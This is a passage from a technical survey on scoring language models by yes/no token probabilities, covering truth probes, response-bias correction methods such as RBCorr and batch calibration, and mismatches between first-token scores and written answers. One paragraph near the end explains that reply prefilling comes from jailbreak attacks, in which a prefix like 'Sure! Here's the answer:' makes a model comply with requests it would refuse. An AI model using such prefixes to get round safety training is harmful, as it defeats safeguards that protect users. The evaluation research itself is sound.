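Haller and colleagues compared Kadavath and colleagues' P(True), using six examples in the prompt, to a linear probe and a small neural-network probe. On the original simple statements, all three had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All three got worse as perplexity rose, and P(True) got worse fastest, with a slope of −0.64, compared with −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the neural-network probe. Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardized, but a fully standardized slope with one predictor can't be steeper than −1, and some of their other slopes are as steep as −1.76. The slopes are therefore safer for ranking the methods than for estimating how many points a typo lowers AUROC.

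Perplexity doesn't fully explain the harm to the probes. Translation hardly raised perplexity, yet it hurt the neural-network probe more than the other changes did. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a statement is safe because its text is easy for the model to predict.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the knowledge itself is brittle. Their main argument rests on having trained each probe on statements altered in the same way as the ones it judged. A probe's failures therefore can't come from meeting an unfamiliar kind of text, so the model's activations must separate true from false less well. This is a good argument about the activations, but it doesn't explain why they separate less well. A model may fail to recognize a misspelled name and still hold the fact about the person.

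Another of their tests favours this reading. They selected the MMLU questions that Llama answered correctly in the ordinary format, so the model had at least some access to the right answers. P(True) fell about as steeply on those questions as on the full set (−0.67 and −0.59). If the errors came mainly from facts the model had never learned, P(True) should have fallen less steeply on the questions it could already answer.

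The results for larger models are harder to interpret. The neural-network probe was much less robust on the 70-billion-parameter Llama than on the smaller ones, while P(True) became slightly more robust with size. It seems more likely that the probe missed something than that the largest model's knowledge became more fragile while its answers became more robust.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

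"The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is neither true nor false in any useful sense, because neither place exists. Asking the model a yes/no question about it still produces a yes-score. A score near 0.5 could mean that the model detects that the names are unfamiliar, that it has conflicting evidence, or that a bias towards one answer word cancels weak evidence for the other.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) let 16 open models of 3 to 15 billion parameters decline to judge a statement. They asked whether the statement was correct and offered six numbered options: correct, incorrect, not enough knowledge, too ambiguous, all of the above, and none of the above. The prompt ended with "The final answer is", and they read the probability of each number as the next token. They added the probabilities of the third and fourth options for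 a "neither" score, and used the last two to check whether the model had understood the instructions.

The statements covered the locations of cities, the meanings of words and the uses of medicines, in positive and negated forms. For the "neither" cases, a program generated names that imitate the letter patterns of real ones. The table covers only the statements about word meanings and shows the share of each kind that three methods classified correctly, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

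| Method | True statements | False statements | Neither | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | 55% | 89% | 62% | 69% |
| Two-way probe that can reject unusual statements | 81% | 85% | 7% | 58% |
| Three-way probe | 86% | 86% | 98% | 90% |

Judged by its option probabilities, the model called 32% of the true statements and 37% of the made-up ones false. It almost never called a made-up statement true. So it leaned toward "incorrect" when in doubt, even though two options let it say that it didn't know. Hardly any probability went to anything but the first four options, so its answers were in the expected form.

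Gemma-2-9B chose "neither" too often for cities and word meanings, but "correct" too often for medicines. Some base models performed close to chance on the harder datasets, and small changes to the instructions could lower accuracy. Adding a third answer removes one source of false confidence, but the model can also be biased toward or against that answer.

The two-way probe, which had no third answer, labelled 62% of the made-up statements false and 31% true, even though it had a rule for setting aside statements with unusual scores. Anyone who reads a plain yes-score risks the same error when a name is misspelled or obscure.

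The three-way probe's 98% on made-up words deserves some caution because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained it on labelled examples, and a probe that only detected strange spelling would also do well on "Kharter is not a synonym of a greging". Its results on real words are better evidence. The probe correctly identified 86% of the true statements, compared with 55% for the option probabilities, so many of the model's errors on real words probably don't come from missing knowledge.

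### Missing knowledge or a bad reading of it

All this evidence relies on probes, and a probe can succeed without detecting any knowledge stored in the model. If false statements in a dataset tend to contain certain words, a probe can learn to recognise those words. *Still no lie detector for language models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) raises this kind of objection. According to Marks and Tegmark, it showed that an earlier set of truth probes failed on statements containing "not". Even a probe that works on such statements might be detecting only whether people commonly believe them.

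Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much wording can explain. Garg trained classifiers on nothing but the short sequences of words and letters in each of Marks and Tegmark's statements, without any language model. The accuracy of such a classifier is a floor, and a probe has to beat it before its success says anything about the model. The share of the remaining room that a probe gains is

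(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor).

The floor was close to chance within most of the sets, but it was 0.97 to 0.99 for the "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. A classifier can score this high by learning from the labels to give each number word one weight when it comes first and the opposite weight when it comes second. The sum of the two weights then shows which number is larger. We therefore learn almost nothing about the model from a probe that scores 99% on number statements after training on number statements. This also weakens the case that probes beat prompting on that material.

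Marks and Tegmark's probes did much better than Garg's wording classifier when tested on a different kind of statement from those used in training. After training on the number statements, the classifier got 49% on Spanish translations and the probes got 97%, which closes (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the gap between the classifier's accuracy and 100%. After training on positive and negated city statements, the classifier got 50% on negated translations and the probes got 96–99%. The wording of city statements doesn't show what the Spanish word "silla" means, so the probes must be using information from the model.

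Marks and Tegmark also showed that this information affects the answer. While LLaMA-13B was processing a correct translation, they subtracted the direction in its activations that separated true from false statements about cities. On average, the model went from answering TRUE with 77% probability to answering FALSE with 89% probability. The same kind of change at other statements in the prompt had no effect, so the direction doesn't simply make the model more likely to write one of these two words.

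*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task failed on very different ones, and that combining several probes did not reliably fix this. Marks and Tegmark's probes may have transferred so well because the short factual sentences in their sets are similar in structure. Negation, however, seems to be a weakness of particular probes. When Haller and colleagues trained their neural-network probe on negated statements, it did as well on them as on the originals.

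The prompt also affects a probe's direction and accuracy. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on bare statements and on the same statements with a request to judge their correctness. The resulting directions were very different, and for some factual tasks they were almost at right angles. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that adding examples to the prompt generally made probes on Llama 3.1 8B more accurate, and that on MMLU, examples with some wrong answers helped about as much as examples with only correct ones. Comparing a score from a prompt with examples to a probe on a bare statement therefore changes both the method and the prompt, so a fair comparison would use the same prompt for both.

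A score can be wrong because the model never learned the fact or because the score fails to use what the model learned, and the more likely cause depends on the fact. For simple facts about cities and translations, the transfer results better support the second explanation. Both causes seem to affect CREAK. GPT-J's probe was right on 71.0% of the claims and its score on 50.4%, so up to 21 percentage points of the score's errors may come from failing to use information in the model. The true figure could be lower, because Liu and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same kind of claim, and the probe may have learned to recognise how crowdworkers phrase false claims. The probe was wrong on the other 29%, and a 6-billion-parameter model probably never learned many of those facts.

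An evaluator who has only the probabilities can still get some idea of why the model got the Sting question wrong by asking variations, such as "Is Sting a singer?", "Is Sting a firefighter?" and "What is Sting's job?", which test different parts of the same knowledge. If the model gives "yes" a high score for singer, police officer and firefighter alike, it is probably biased toward "yes". If it is wrong only about police officer, the name of Sting's band, The Police, is the more likely cause.

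## Measuring and correcting a preference for yes or no

Response bias is a preference for one answer word that doesn't depend on which answer is right. Psychologists call a similar bias in people acquiescence, the tendency to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content. In language models, response bias is one of the easier faults to correct, because an evaluator who has the probabilities can often estimate it from about a hundred questions and subtract it.

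### Measuring the bias

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, measure response bias as the total variation distance (TVD) between the right answers and the model's answers,

TVD = ½ Σ |G(x) − M(x)|,

where the sum runs over the possible answers, G(x) is the share of questions whose right answer is x, and M(x) is the share to which the model answers x. Suppose the right answer is yes for half the questions, but the model says yes to 70% of them. Then

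TVD = ½ (|0.5 − 0.7| + |0.5 − 0.3|) = 0.20.

On a balanced yes/no test, the TVD ranges from 0 to 0.5, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. To find which word the model prefers, which the TVD doesn't show, an evaluator can subtract the share of no answers from the share of yes answers, as Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) did in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*. The result is +0.40 in the example, and a negative value would mean the model leans toward no.

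Accuracy on any test is also at most 1 − TVD. If a model answers yes to 70% of the questions and yes is correct for only 50%, at least 20% of its answers are wrong. But a low TVD doesn't guarantee high accuracy. A model that got every question on a balanced test wrong would answer yes half the time and have a TVD of 0.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, measure bias and accuracy together by calculating a model's accuracy separately on questions whose answer is yes and questions whose answer is no, then taking the lower of the two. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0%, and one that guesses scores about 50%. They gave 29 models 14,320 questions about inferences with words such as "probably" and "might", and only nine models scored above chance.

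All of these measures count answers, so they can hide how strong a preference is. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) also average the probabilities the model gives each answer. A model that gives "yes" 0.55 and "no" 0.45 on every question has only a slight bias by this average, but it always answers yes. If the questions are easy enough, the average probabilities can also lean strongly to one side without changing the answers. Reif and Schwartz therefore recommend reporting the average probabilities together with how much accuracy differs between the answers.

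### Why a constant bias leaves the ranking unchanged

The simplest model of response bias adds the same amount b to the log-odds of every question:

observed log-odds = unbiased log-odds + b.

A bias of 1 in log-odds multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. This raises a yes-score of 0.50 to 0.73, but it raises a score of 0.99 only to 0.996. The same bias can therefore change many answers on a hard test and almost none on an easy one.

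Suppose two true items have unbiased log-odds of 2.0 and 0.5, and two false items have −0.5 and −2.0. With a cut-off of 0, all four answers are right. A bias of 1.5 raises the log-odds to 3.5, 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5, so the model answers yes to one false item and its accuracy falls to 75%. Both true items still score higher than both false ones, so the AUROC remains 1. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 1.5 makes all four answers right again.

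Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found a bias of this kind when GPT-3 labelled film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". With one prompt, the model gave "Positive" a high probability for most reviews, including many negative ones. If the cut-off for labelling a review "Positive" had been a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.50, 94% of all the reviews would have been labelled correctly.

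The AUROC stays the same only if the bias is the same for every item. Gemma leaned toward yes more strongly on decimals than on integers, so in a test that mixed them, a false item with decimals could rank above a true item with integers. Estimating the bias separately for each kind of question is safer.

### Three ways to estimate the bias

Zhao and colleagues estimate the bias by asking a question with no content. They keep the instructions and worked examples, replace the item with "N/A", and read the probabilities of the two answers. An unbiased model should give each 50%. With two labelled reviews in the prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They then divide each answer's probability for a real item by its probability for the empty one. A review with 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative" gets

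0.60 / 0.618 ≈ 0.97 and 0.40 / 0.382 ≈ 1.05,

so the answer changes to "Negative". In practice they average the probabilities over "N/A", a mask placeholder and an empty string. They call the method contextual calibration, but distinguish it from calibration in the usual statistical sense, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

The formula then applies a softmax to the two quotients. This gives the same answer as dividing each quotient by their sum, but it pulls confident scores toward the middle. A review with 0.99 for "Positive" would end up at 0.83 with the softmax and 0.98 with division by the sum. Dividing by the sum is therefore better for an evaluator who wants to keep a usable yes-score.

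An empty question can itself favor one answer. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of tasks that ask how two texts are related. If both texts are "N/A", they match, which may make the model more likely to give one of the answers. On the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, Zhao and colleagues' correction lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9%. The question "Is N/A greater than N/A?" has a similar flaw, since nothing is greater than itself and "No" is arguably the right answer.

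Zhou and colleagues instead estimate the bias from the real questions. They average each answer's log-probability over a batch of questions, then subtract that average from the answer's log-probability on each question. They don't need to know the right answers, and about ten questions were enough for good results. With one worked example per answer, this method raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy over 13 tasks from 66.2% to 74.4%, while the empty-question correction lowered it to 62.4%.

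RBCorr uses the same subtraction, but takes the averages from a separate set of labelled questions with equal numbers of each right answer. Suppose that on such a set the average log-probability is −0.4 for "Yes" and −1.6 for "No". A new item has −0.7 for "Yes" and −1.0 for "No", so the uncorrected answer is yes. The corrected values are

Yes: −0.7 − (−0.4) = −0.3

No: −1.0 − (−1.6) = +0.6,

and the answer changes to no. "Yes" was ahead on this item, but by much less than usual. The corrected values aren't log-probabilities, which can't be positive, and only the difference between them has a meaning. In log-odds, the item had +0.3, the average was +1.2, and the corrected value is −0.9, which lowers the yes-score from 0.57 to 0.29.

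When there are two possible answers, each of these corrections subtracts one constant from every item's log-odds. The corrections differ only in where they put the cut-off, and none can change the AUROC.

RBCorr puts the cut-off halfway between the average log-odds of the true items and that of the false items. This works well if the two groups are about equally spread out, but if the true items vary much more than the false ones, a different cut-off may give fewer errors. Someone with labelled questions can search for the best cut-off directly. Zhou and colleagues tried something close to this, multiplying the batch averages by a factor chosen on 128 labelled examples. This raised average accuracy only from 74.3% to 75.3%.

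### When true and false items are unbalanced

Subtracting batch averages assumes that an unbiased model would favour the two answers equally across the batch. If most of the correct answers are yes, a good model should favour "yes", and the correction treats this as bias.

Suppose an unbiased model gives true items log-odds that average +2 and false items log-odds that average −2, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With a cut-off of zero, it is right on 97.7% of each. If 90% of the batch is true, the average log-odds are

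0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6.

Subtracting 1.6 turns every true item with a value below 1.6 into a no. About a third of the true items are below 1.6, so overall accuracy falls to 69%. Averages from a balanced set would be zero here, so subtracting them would change nothing.

A mild imbalance between yes and no answers may do little harm to the batch correction. About 62% of the right answers in BoolQ are yes, and the correction still raised PaLM 2-S's accuracy on BoolQ from 84.0% to 87.8% and left the larger PaLM 2-L at 90%. Numerical inequality tests that include each pair in both orders are balanced by design, so batch averages are safe to use on them without labels.

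Imbalance can also distort the measurement of bias. The model in this example has no bias, but comparing it with an even split would give a TVD of 0.38. The formula above avoids this by using the actual shares of the answers. For average probabilities, Reif and Schwartz average the true and false items separately and then take the mean of the two, so that each group counts equally.

If 90% of future questions also have the answer yes, the most accurate cut-off in the example is about −0.55, which gets 98.8% of them right by favouring "yes". That cut-off suits someone who wants as many right answers as possible, but the balanced cut-off is better for measuring how well the model distinguishes true from false.

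### How well the corrections work

Bhatt and Ivanova tested RBCorr on 12 open models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families. They used two sizes from each family, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Their yes/no questions covered addition and subtraction ("Is 2 plus 4 equal to 6?"), short reading exercises ("Julie travelled to the park. Is Julie in the bedroom?"), properties of things ("Does an iguana bask in the sun?") and everyday situations. They repeated the correction with 100 random sets of 100 labelled questions and took the median result, and found that larger sets improved the results little.

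The table compares the three corrections on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, with two worked examples in the prompt. The last three columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Questions | Version | Accuracy before | TVD before | Empty question | Batch averages | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Base | 74.2% | 0.203 | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| Arithmetic | Instruction-tuned | 78.8% | 0.159 | +3.2 | +5.2 | +5.8 |
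| Reading | Base | 59.0% | 0.410 | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| Reading | Instruction-tuned | 86.6% | 0.131 | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Properties | Base | 79.0% | 0.185 | +6.9 | +8.5 | +8.0 |
| Properties | Instruction-tuned | 86.3% | 0.036 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Situations | Base | 65.9% | 0.305 | +6.6 | +6.0 | +6.6 |
| Situations | Instruction-tuned | 75.0% | 0.122 | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

The base model's reading accuracy was 59.0%, exactly the highest that a TVD of 0.410 allows, so all its mistakes must have been the same word. RBCorr raised its accuracy to 87.9%, slightly above the instruction-tuned model's uncorrected 86.6%. Most of the difference between the two models' uncorrected scores came from a badly placed cut-off, so comparing only those scores would greatly overstate how much instruction tuning improved the model's reading.

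RBCorr's lead over the batch averages is small, but all the datasets were balanced, so the batch averages were already close to those of a balanced set. RBCorr's main advantage, its use of labels, should matter more on unbalanced questions, which the comparison didn't include.

Correcting with the empty question worked reasonably well on these yes/no sets but is less reliable elsewhere. It lowered the base model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points on four-way multiple-choice questions, while the other two corrections changed accuracy by less than one point. Reif and Schwartz tested it on 279 tasks and ten models and found that it improved accuracy little or not at all and made the bias of instruction-tuned models substantially worse.

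An evaluator can't estimate the bias once and reuse the result. Bhatt and Ivanova applied corrections from one dataset, model or prompt format to another, and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction. Transfers between datasets succeeded in 22% of cases, and transfers between models of the same family or between prompt formats in 10%. This test is strict, especially where the original gain was so small that chance could decide whether 80% of it survived. But even on average, transfers between datasets raised accuracy by only 1.3 points, and the other two kinds left it practically unchanged.

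### Which word models prefer

With worked examples in the prompt, the 12 models leaned moderately toward "No" on the yes/no questions. Zhao and colleagues had found that GPT-3 tends to repeat the answer of the last example. When the examples were three positive reviews followed by a negative one, its 2.7-billion-parameter version answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. This tendency can't explain the lean toward "No", because the last example in each of Bhatt and Ivanova's yes/no prompts was answered "Yes".

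A 2025 study of 16 models from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families shows how easily a preference for yes or no can reverse. Without examples in the prompt, all four families leaned toward yes on questions about the properties of things, but three of them leaned toward no on questions about everyday situations. Adding examples to the prompt also reversed the preference in some families.

That study also tried to measure a general preference from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after only the marker that begins a text. Subtracting these from the scores often overcorrected. On the questions about situations, with examples in the prompt, the subtraction reversed the average bias and left it about the same size. A model's preference without a question is therefore a poor guide to its preference in a particular test.

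Hasan and colleagues likewise found that some models strongly preferred yes and others no. They also cite *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025), which found that models leaned toward "no" in English. The human tendency to say yes too often is therefore not a reliable guide to a model's bias.

### Asking the question both ways

An evaluator can also cancel the bias by asking each question and its opposite. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) uses such pairs to separate three possible reasons for an ordinary "yes". A model may favour agreeing with whatever the question proposes (the verdict), the word "yes" itself, or the option that the prompt prints first.

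Huang put twenty moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, testing some models at several levels of reasoning, and collected 1.35 million replies. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action, and others asked whether it opposed the action. Each ended with either "yes or no" or "no or yes". Another version replaced the words with letters, where A meant yes in half the prompts and no in the other half.

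Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses a claim when doing so takes a "yes", and p₋ the probability that it endorses the same claim when doing so takes a "no". Huang computes

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull = p₊ − p₋.

The stance is positive if the average of p₊ and p₋ is above one half. A preference for "yes" raises p₊ and lowers p₋, so these changes largely cancel in the stance but affect the pull.

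The same calculation works for facts. Suppose a model gives "Is 5 greater than 7?" a yes-score of 0.70 and "Is 5 less than 7?" a yes-score of 0.98. For the claim that 5 is greater, p₊ is 0.70 and p₋ is 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, so the stance is −0.28 and the pull is 0.68. The negative stance correctly indicates that the claim is false, although the model's answer to the first question alone would have been a wrong "yes".

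Log-odds allow a more exact correction. If the unbiased log-odds of the claim are s and the bias is b, the log-odds of "yes" are s + b for the question and −s + b for its opposite. Half of the first minus the second is s, and half their sum is b. In the example the log-odds are 0.85 and 3.89, so s is −1.52 and b is 2.37. Converting s back to a probability gives a corrected yes-score of 0.18 for "Is 5 greater than 7?"

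This method needs twice as many runs, but it needs no labels or balanced set, and it allows the bias to differ from one pair to the next. The two questions must be true opposites. "Greater" and "less" are not, because both answers are no when the numbers are equal. "Approve" and "oppose" are not either, because someone can do neither. Adding "not" is risky, because "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like an invitation to agree. Hasan and colleagues found accuracy gaps of up to 64 percentage points between questions that had the same meaning but expressed the negation differently.

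Huang found that the source of the bias differed between models. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, so it said no to nearly everything. Of this, −0.70 came from the word itself and −0.21 from its printed position. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a bias of only −0.08, but in the version with letters it favoured whichever letter meant yes, by 0.42. Perhaps a preference for agreeing and a bias against the word "yes" cancelled out in the ordinary questions, or the letters created a preference that the words don't.

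That figure also depends on the wording. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", Luna's preference for the affirmative letter fell from 0.42 to 0.13 and was no longer clearly different from zero. The source of the bias matters less to an evaluator who only wants the model's answer, because a preference for the verdict, the word or the position affects p₊ and p₋ in opposite directions and largely cancels in the average.

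Huang used moral dilemmas, which have no agreed right answers, and counted sampled replies instead of reading probabilities. The preference for yes or no changed the answers most on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided, as expected if the preference adds a constant to the log-odds. It should therefore have less effect on simple facts about which a model is confident.

### What correction cannot repair

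A correction only moves the cut-off, so it can't help a model that ranks true and false items no better than chance. On the questions about situations, RBCorr lowered the base Llama's TVD from 0.305 to 0.018, but accuracy rose only to 72.5%. The remaining errors were split almost evenly between wrong yeses and wrong noes, so moving the cut-off further would mostly trade one kind for the other.

Subtracting the average score also can't correct a mistake about a particular item. If the name of Sting's band, The Police, makes the model call him a police officer, the average over a hundred other questions doesn't reflect that association. Subtracting it may change the answer, but only if the score was already close to the cut-off. Asking the question both ways may not help either, since the association could raise the probability of "yes" for "Is Sting a police officer?" and of "no" for the opposite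 question.

These methods also cannot fix a low answer mass, a missing spelling or a wrong reading position. A correction may even hide such an error by removing the lopsided answers that would have revealed it, so the evaluator should check the answer mass first and report accuracy before and after correction.

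## When the score and the written answer disagree

The yes-score depends on one token and the written answer on the whole reply, so they can differ even when the evaluator has measured both correctly. Which to use depends on why they differ and what the evaluator wants to know.

### Causes, and what the answer mass reveals

The correct answer to "Is 17 × 23 greater than 400?" is no. Even if the next-token probabilities favour "Yes" over "No", the model may not write "yes" as its answer, as these replies show.

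| Cause | Possible reply | Answer mass at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| An opening | "Sure! The answer is no." | Low |
| A refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't answer that." | Low |
| Reasoning first | "17 × 23 is 391, so no." | Low |
| A change of mind | "Yes. 17 × 23 is 391, which is below 400, so no." | High |

In the first three cases, the answer mass is low because another token, such as "Sure" or "I", has most of the probability. That token is a clue to what the model is about to write, but it may not be enough, because "I" can begin "I think so" as well as "I can't answer that". The evaluator has to read some replies to see how they continue.

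A greedy reply can begin with something other than an answer even when the answer mass is above one half. If "Yes" has probability 0.30, "No" 0.25 and "Sure" 0.45, the answer mass is 0.55, but greedy decoding writes "Sure". An answer token is guaranteed to come first, whatever the other tokens' probabilities are, only if its own probability is above one half.

The answer mass can't show whether the model later switches to a different answer, because the reply still begins with an answer word. Detecting a switch requires reading the rest of the reply.

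Mistakes in the evaluator's code can also make the score and the written answer disagree. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on whether a picture contains a given object. On all 9,000 questions, the model began its reply with "Yes" or "No" preceded by a space. A scoring rule that compared the lower-case tokens without the space counted 924 of its 1,644 "No" answers on the hardest set as yes, which lowered measured accuracy on that set from 83.1% to 69.9%. With another model, InstructBLIP, the mistake was in parsing the written answer. The decoded text didn't begin with the answer, and a parser that searched for the first "yes" or "no" in effect marked every reply as yes, while a score based on the right tokens stayed accurate.

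### What the early chat models did

The best-known measurements of this mismatch come from chat models now several generations old. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They recorded the option letter with the highest first-token probability, then let the model write a greedy reply and used a trained classifier to identify which option the model chose in that reply. On survey questions, the classifier identified the chosen option 99% of the time, compared with only 55% for simple string matching.

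The table gives the results on MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, with an instruction to "only give a single letter".

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy by text | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
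| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

First-token answers and written answers can be about equally accurate and still disagree on many questions. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the two accuracies were less than a percentage point apart, but the answers differed on 15.1% of the questions. The accuracies were close because the text was right and the first token wrong about as often as the reverse. An evaluator who wants to use the score in place of the text therefore has to compare the two answers question by question.

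On 414 survey questions about public issues, Llama 2 7B's first-token answer differed from its written answer up to 66.2% of the time. Refusals accounted for much of the mismatch, since the model declined to answer up to about half of the questions. It also refused every MMLU question in the subject "moral scenarios", though the first-token method still recorded an answer for each one.

Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch on the survey questions for five of the six models. Adding a sample question that ended "Answer: C" to the prompt led to more mismatch than the strictest instruction did for five of the six. With the sample, Llama 2 70B's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. Under the strictest instruction, its first-token choice was C 32% of the time.

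A follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), tested whether answers changed under typos, swapped words and reordered options. It measured inconsistency by the entropy of a model's answers over repeated runs, which is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if it splits evenly between two options. Under reordering, Llama 2 7B had an entropy of 1.04 by first token and 0.68 by text. Gemma 7B, which had a mismatch of 56.8%, had 0.87 and 0.56. But Mistral 7B v0.2, which had a mismatch of only 10.2%, had an entropy of 0.52 by both methods, and its first-token answers were slightly more robust than its text answers under typos and word swaps. The written answers were thus more robust than the first-token answers in models whose first token often didn't match the text.

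Some of the trouble came from reading the wrong position. Llama 2 always began its replies with a space token, and Gemma usually began with "Answer:". Reading the second token for Llama and the third for Gemma made the scores slightly more robust, but they were still less robust than the written answers.

All of these questions had lettered options, so applying the results to yes/no questions is an inference. The mismatch is probably smaller there, because a reply more naturally begins with "Yes" than with a bare "C". *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides some support from six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With built-in reasoning off or at its minimum, most of the models replied to yes/no questions with only the answer roughly 80–100% of the time. About 5% of all the yes/no replies contained visible reasoning, compared with 46% for multiple choice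 and nearly 100% for open questions. The paper does not compare written answers with probabilities, but a mismatch is unlikely when the whole reply is "yes".

Harder yes/no questions change this. Lei and colleagues also rewrote exam questions that had numerical answers so that the model only had to judge a proposed answer, such as whether a certain rectangle has an area of 50. On these questions, Qwen3-32B showed some working in 37% of its replies, even with its reasoning mode off.

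### Prefilling the reply

An evaluator can avoid an opening such as "Sure" by prefilling the start of the reply and then reading the next-token probabilities. The model continues the prefilled words as if it had written them.

Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, using the prefix "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is: ". They tested eight open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 14 multiple-choice tests. Every model's average accuracy rose, by between 1.8 points for Ministral-8B and 25.9 points for Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy on an individual test could still fall, as it did for Gemma-7B, which went from 77.5% to 64.3% on a test of moral decisions.

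A clearer prompt would have produced much of the largest gain from the prefix. Gemma-2-9B scored 33.9% on MMLU with the original prompt, 70.2% when the prompt also told it to answer only with one of the options, and 72.1% with the prefix. The added instruction lowered other models' scores. Mistral-Nemo-12B fell from 80.6% to 69.8% on one science test with the instruction, but scored 80.8% with the prefix.

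Cappelletti and colleagues distinguish two problems that prefilling might fix. In misalignment, the first token isn't one of the answer options, as when the reply begins "I believe the answer is A". In misinterpretation, the first token matches an option but doesn't mean it, as when the reply is "A possible answer could be C" and the scoring rule counts the article as option A. The same error would occur on a yes/no question if a reply starting "No problem" or "No doubt" were scored as "no". The answer mass reveals misalignment but not misinterpretation, because the misread token counts towards it.

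To measure wrong first tokens, they checked how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was an option letter. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the prefix raised this share from 9.5% to 99.3%. For Phi-4 on MMLU, the share rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%, and for Mistral-Nemo on a test about social situations, it fell from 56.5% to 53.9%. The answer mass therefore needs checking again after prefilling.

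Their results also show that a score can be right even when the model is about to write something else. On the SciQ science questions, Llama's most probable first token was an option letter only 2.4% of the time. Yet choosing the most probable option letter gave the right answer to 97.1% of the questions, and prefilling raised this only to 98.3%. For Gemma-2-9B, the same method was right on only 31.8% of the questions without the prefix, but on 98.3% with it. A low answer mass is a reason to check the score against the text, but it doesn't prove the score wrong.

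The evidence on misread tokens is weaker. Cappelletti and colleagues counted the different tokens that followed a valid letter and divided the count by the percentage of valid first tokens. With prefilling, this figure fell from 4.38 to 0.05 for Llama on MMLU. The division lowers the figure whenever the share of valid tokens rises, but multiplying back shows that the number of different continuations also fell, from about 42 to about 5. On SciQ there was about one continuation both before and after prefilling, so the whole improvement came from the division. The count is also an indirect measure of misreading, because "A." and "A)" are different continuations but both are plain answers. For a yes/no question, an evaluator can prefill "No" and check whether the next token is a comma or a full stop, which suggests an answer, or a word like "problem", which does not.

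Prefilling came from attacks on safety training, in which a prefix such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. On a sensitive question, a prefilled score therefore estimates the answer the model would give if it had already agreed to answer, and can't show whether the model would have refused.

Prefilling the reply can also make answers worse. When Lei and colleagues began the replies of four models with "The answer is" and an opening bracket for the answer, accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 83.9% to 74.7%. Accuracy stayed at 83.9% when they instead told the same models to answer directly without reasoning. That instruction removed almost all visible reasoning, so the loss of reasoning can't explain the nine-point drop. The prefix itself is the likely cause. Some prefilled replies left the bracket empty or unclosed. Others gave an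 answer, explained it, and then gave a different one, which can't be detected from a first-token score.

Cappelletti and colleagues compared prefilled scores with scores from models that were often about to write something other than a letter, while Lei and colleagues started from written answers that models mostly gave directly. Prefilling seems worth trying when the answer mass is low, but risky when it is already high.

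A less intrusive method keeps the reply as it is and changes where the probabilities are read. *The First Token Knows* (2026) has the model write a greedy reply, skips spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", and reads the probabilities at the first token with any content. This would work well for Gemma 7B, which tends to start with "Answer:". It works less well when the reply opens with a long preamble, because the model may already have argued for one side there.

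### Newer models that open with one word

Some 2026 models put nearly all of the probability on a single first token. Kim and No (2026) measured this in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* on mathematical word problems, where replies tend to start with words like "First", "Let" or "To". The most probable first token had an average probability of 99.5% in the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B and 97.4% in Qwen3.6-27B.

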